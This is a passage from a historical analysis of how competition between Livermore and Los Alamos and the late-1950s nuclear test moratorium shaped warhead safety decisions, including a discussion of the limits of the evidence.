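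In a conversation that the State Department recorded around the time of the Geneva meeting of experts, American officials considered a compromise that would suspend only tests large enough for a monitoring system to detect. Quarles saw no point in banning smaller tests, because no one could enforce the ban. Exempting them would have let Livermore check whether a new primary was one-point safe, but the laboratory could have shown that the primary still worked only if the limit was high enough. With a very low limit, Livermore would have been in the same position as Los Alamos with its delayed weapon, knowing how to make the warhead safe but not how well it would perform.

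### How much can this episode show?

Six cases are too few to measure the effect of competition, and they are not independent. The W47 appears twice, and the W45 and B43 had the same ageing problem. Competition is also only one of several possible reasons why Livermore met its date with a workaround while Los Alamos let a weapon run late. Livermore was the newer laboratory and had more to prove, but Polaris also had a higher priority than most weapons, and a safing device may not have been feasible for the Los Alamos weapon.

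The public record probably leaves out some cautious decisions and some overridden warnings. A warhead that officials held back would not appear in Miller and colleagues' list of deployed warheads, and the delayed Los Alamos weapon is known only because Thorn and Westervelt mentioned it while writing about hydronuclear experiments. Officials may have made other cautious decisions that nobody has described. Documents that might show someone overriding a warning are also the least likely to be released.

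None of the doubtful primaries caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but this is poor evidence that the risk was small. Published accounts describe no accident in which the explosive in an unrepaired B28 detonated, so luck in avoiding such accidents would explain the record as well as a safe design would.

There is also no similar record for Soviet warheads, which would be the natural comparison because their designers were in the same rivalry and stopped testing for almost as long. If Soviet warheads had fewer faults, perhaps because larger missiles could carry heavier and simpler designs, that would suggest the American demand for small warheads contributed to the problem. A similar number of faults would suggest that introducing new designs without testing was enough to cause them. Without that record, or the example of a country that developed boosted weapons without a rival, nobody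 can say how many of these faults would have been avoided with less competition.
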